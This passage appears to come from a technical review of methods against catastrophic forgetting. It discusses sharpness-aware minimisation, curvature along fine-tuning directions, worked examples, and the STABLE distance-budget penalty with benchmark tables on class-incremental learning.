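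Watts and colleagues then measured κ, the curvature along the fine-tuning direction, at a single fine-tuning learning rate. It rose with the number of pretraining tokens for both optimisers, but with SAM it rose more slowly and stayed lower throughout. Each increase they tried in the peak pretraining learning rate also lowered κ.

They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the base model along the fine-tuning direction, not by reducing how far the weights move. The claim about flattening has good support. The claim about distance also requires comparing how far the weights moved, because forgetting depends on ‖Δ‖²κ and a model with a lower κ may have moved less as well.

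They also caution that the fine-tuning direction depends on the pretraining optimiser. Each base model has its own loss surface, so the same data and fine-tuning recipe move each model along a different path. A lower κ could mean that SAM made the surface flatter, or that fine-tuning happened to follow a gentler path across it.

In the earlier network with 1,000 weights, one direction has curvature 100 and the other 999 have curvature 1. If 5% of the squared length of Δ lies along the sharp direction, κ is 5.95. If only 1% does, κ is 1.99, although the network is equally sharp in both cases.

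Measuring both models along the same directions could separate the two explanations. This makes little sense for networks trained from different starting points, because their individual weights don't correspond. It would be more meaningful for the two versions of OLMo-2-1B, which branched from the same checkpoint only 50 billion tokens earlier.

### Whether the worst case is the right case

The worst-case direction is almost certainly not the one that later training takes. STAR and SAM could still be right to prepare for it, if real moves lie close enough to the sharp directions. In the 1,000-weight network, the answer depends on how much of the move's squared length lies along the sharp direction:

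| Share along the sharp direction | κ | κ after halving the sharp curvature | κ after halving the other 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (random move) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 5.95 | 3.45 | 5.48 |

For a random move, reducing the average curvature helps a lot, while reducing the sharpest curvature achieves almost nothing. The reverse is true when the sharpest direction's share of the move is 5%. The two are equally useful at a share of about 1%, so a slight bias towards the sharpest direction is enough to justify targeting it. Real networks have many more weights and several sharp directions, so the threshold will differ.

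Peng and colleagues found such a bias in continual learning, and in the ablation by Eskandar and colleagues, worst-case perturbations worked better than random ones of equal length. Both results support targeting the sharpest directions. The language-model results are harder to explain this way. Watts and colleagues used small batches, with which SAM should mainly lower the average curvature, but SAM still reduced forgetting.

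Their results with high learning rates may help to reconcile these findings. A high learning rate should mainly limit the largest eigenvalue, yet it lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning direction, as SAM did. The eigenvalues may fall together in practice, as Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed for their training choices. If so, the distinction matters less in practice than in theory.

The worst-case perturbation can also be a useful training signal even if it predicts later updates poorly. The AWP experiments suggested that a random perturbation of a safe size barely moves the weights along the sharp directions. A search for the worst direction finds those directions with a small perturbation. This seems the best argument for the inner maximisation, and it doesn't assume that later updates are adversarial.

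### Limiting the move itself

A method can also make the locality assumption true by keeping later training close to the old solution, but this reduces plasticity. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, proved this trade-off for two linear regression tasks, where training on the second task includes a penalty on the squared distance from the first solution. A stronger penalty makes the model forget less of the first task and learn less of the second. When the tasks are dissimilar, a well-tuned penalty reduces forgetting only partially.

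STABLE adjusts the strength of such a penalty during training to address the stability gap, a sharp drop in accuracy on old tasks just after training switches to a new one. A fixed penalty has to be strong enough for this period, and may hinder learning afterwards.

The theory concerns classifiers that compare an image's features with a stored description of each class, such as the average features of its training images. The margin of an image is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that, near the old solution θ*, no class score changes by more than C‖θ − θ*‖. The true class can then lose at most that much and a rival can gain at most that much, so the margin shrinks by at most

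2C‖θ − θ*‖.

A prediction stays correct if its margin was larger than this bound. With C = 2 and a move of 0.1, for instance, every image with a margin above 0.4 keeps its correct label. The bound is again a product of sensitivity and distance. STABLE limits the distance, while a flatness method such as STAR tries to lower something close to C.

STABLE sets a budget τ for the distance from the previous task's solution θ* and adds 2β(θ − θ*) to the gradient of the new task's loss. The strength β rises while the weights are beyond the budget and decays while they are inside it. The method sets τ from the size of the updates on the first task and keeps it fixed for the whole sequence. Besides Adam's usual state, it stores only one copy of the trainable weights.

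Li, Coppola and colleagues tested it on long class-incremental sequences with two new classes per task. They used a frozen pretrained vision transformer with either LoRA adapters or prompts (trainable vectors fed into each layer). InfLoRA, a specialised competing method, confines each task's adapter to directions that interfere little with old tasks. The table gives average accuracy after the last task.

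| Method | ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | ImageNet-A, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with Adam | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| LoRA with STABLE | 73.1 | 88.8 | 62.3 |
| InfLoRA | 72.5 | 84.9 | 61.7 |
| Prompts with Adam | 68.0 | 83.9 | 56.3 |
| Prompts with STABLE | 73.0 | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| LoRA on all tasks at once | 79.9 | 92.3 | 72.7 |

The gain over LoRA with Adam is very large because that baseline collapsed completely. STABLE's gains over prompts and InfLoRA, between half a point and five points, are more informative. Its lead over InfLoRA on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is within the spread between runs, but STABLE needs far fewer trainable weights. Some STABLE runs also used batches of 24 images where Adam used 128, which could account for part of the difference.

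Adjusting the penalty seems to matter. On ImageNet-A, a fixed penalty reached 56.4% at its best strength, and projecting the weights back to the edge of a fixed ball after each step reached 54.6% at its best radius. The same fixed penalty reached only 38.8% on ImageNet-R, against 73.1% for STABLE. In the runs examined, the weights overshot the budget of 0.203 soon after a task switch and then returned, ending 0.08 to 0.10 from the old solution. Adam's weights levelled off at 5 to 16 times the budget.

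The theorem does not cover the overshoot, because it holds only near θ*. This may matter little for final accuracy, since the weights come back. Within the budget, the worst loss of margin stayed below the bound when the researchers estimated C from some training steps and checked the bound on others. Loss of margin and forgetting also had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across training epochs.

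The bound covers only one task at a time, so small moves over a hundred tasks could still add up. In practice forgetting grew more slowly as tasks accumulated, reaching 4.2 points after 10 tasks, 8.6 after 50 and 9.9 after 100. The oldest third of the tasks had lost no more than the middle third. Li, Coppola and colleagues attribute this to updating θ* after every task, so that each new anchor already works for the earlier tasks. The same reasoning supports recentring the ball in STAR, although STAR recentres at every step and has no limit on total movement.

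Rehearsal also improved STABLE on the 100-task sequence, where a buffer of 2,000 images raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 75.8%, while rehearsal with Adam reached 62.9%. Adding EWC to STABLE lowered accuracy to 71.6%, which suggests that two penalties on weight movement can restrict learning too much. A flatness regulariser might combine better with STABLE, because it would lower the sensitivity C instead of restricting the weights a second time.

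Li, Coppola and colleagues did not try that combination, and they tested only adapters and prompts on pretrained networks. STAR's published gains come from training whole networks, where the weights can move further and a tight distance budget might reduce plasticity more. Training a whole network with STAR alone, with a distance budget alone and with both would show whether flatness still helps when updates are kept small.
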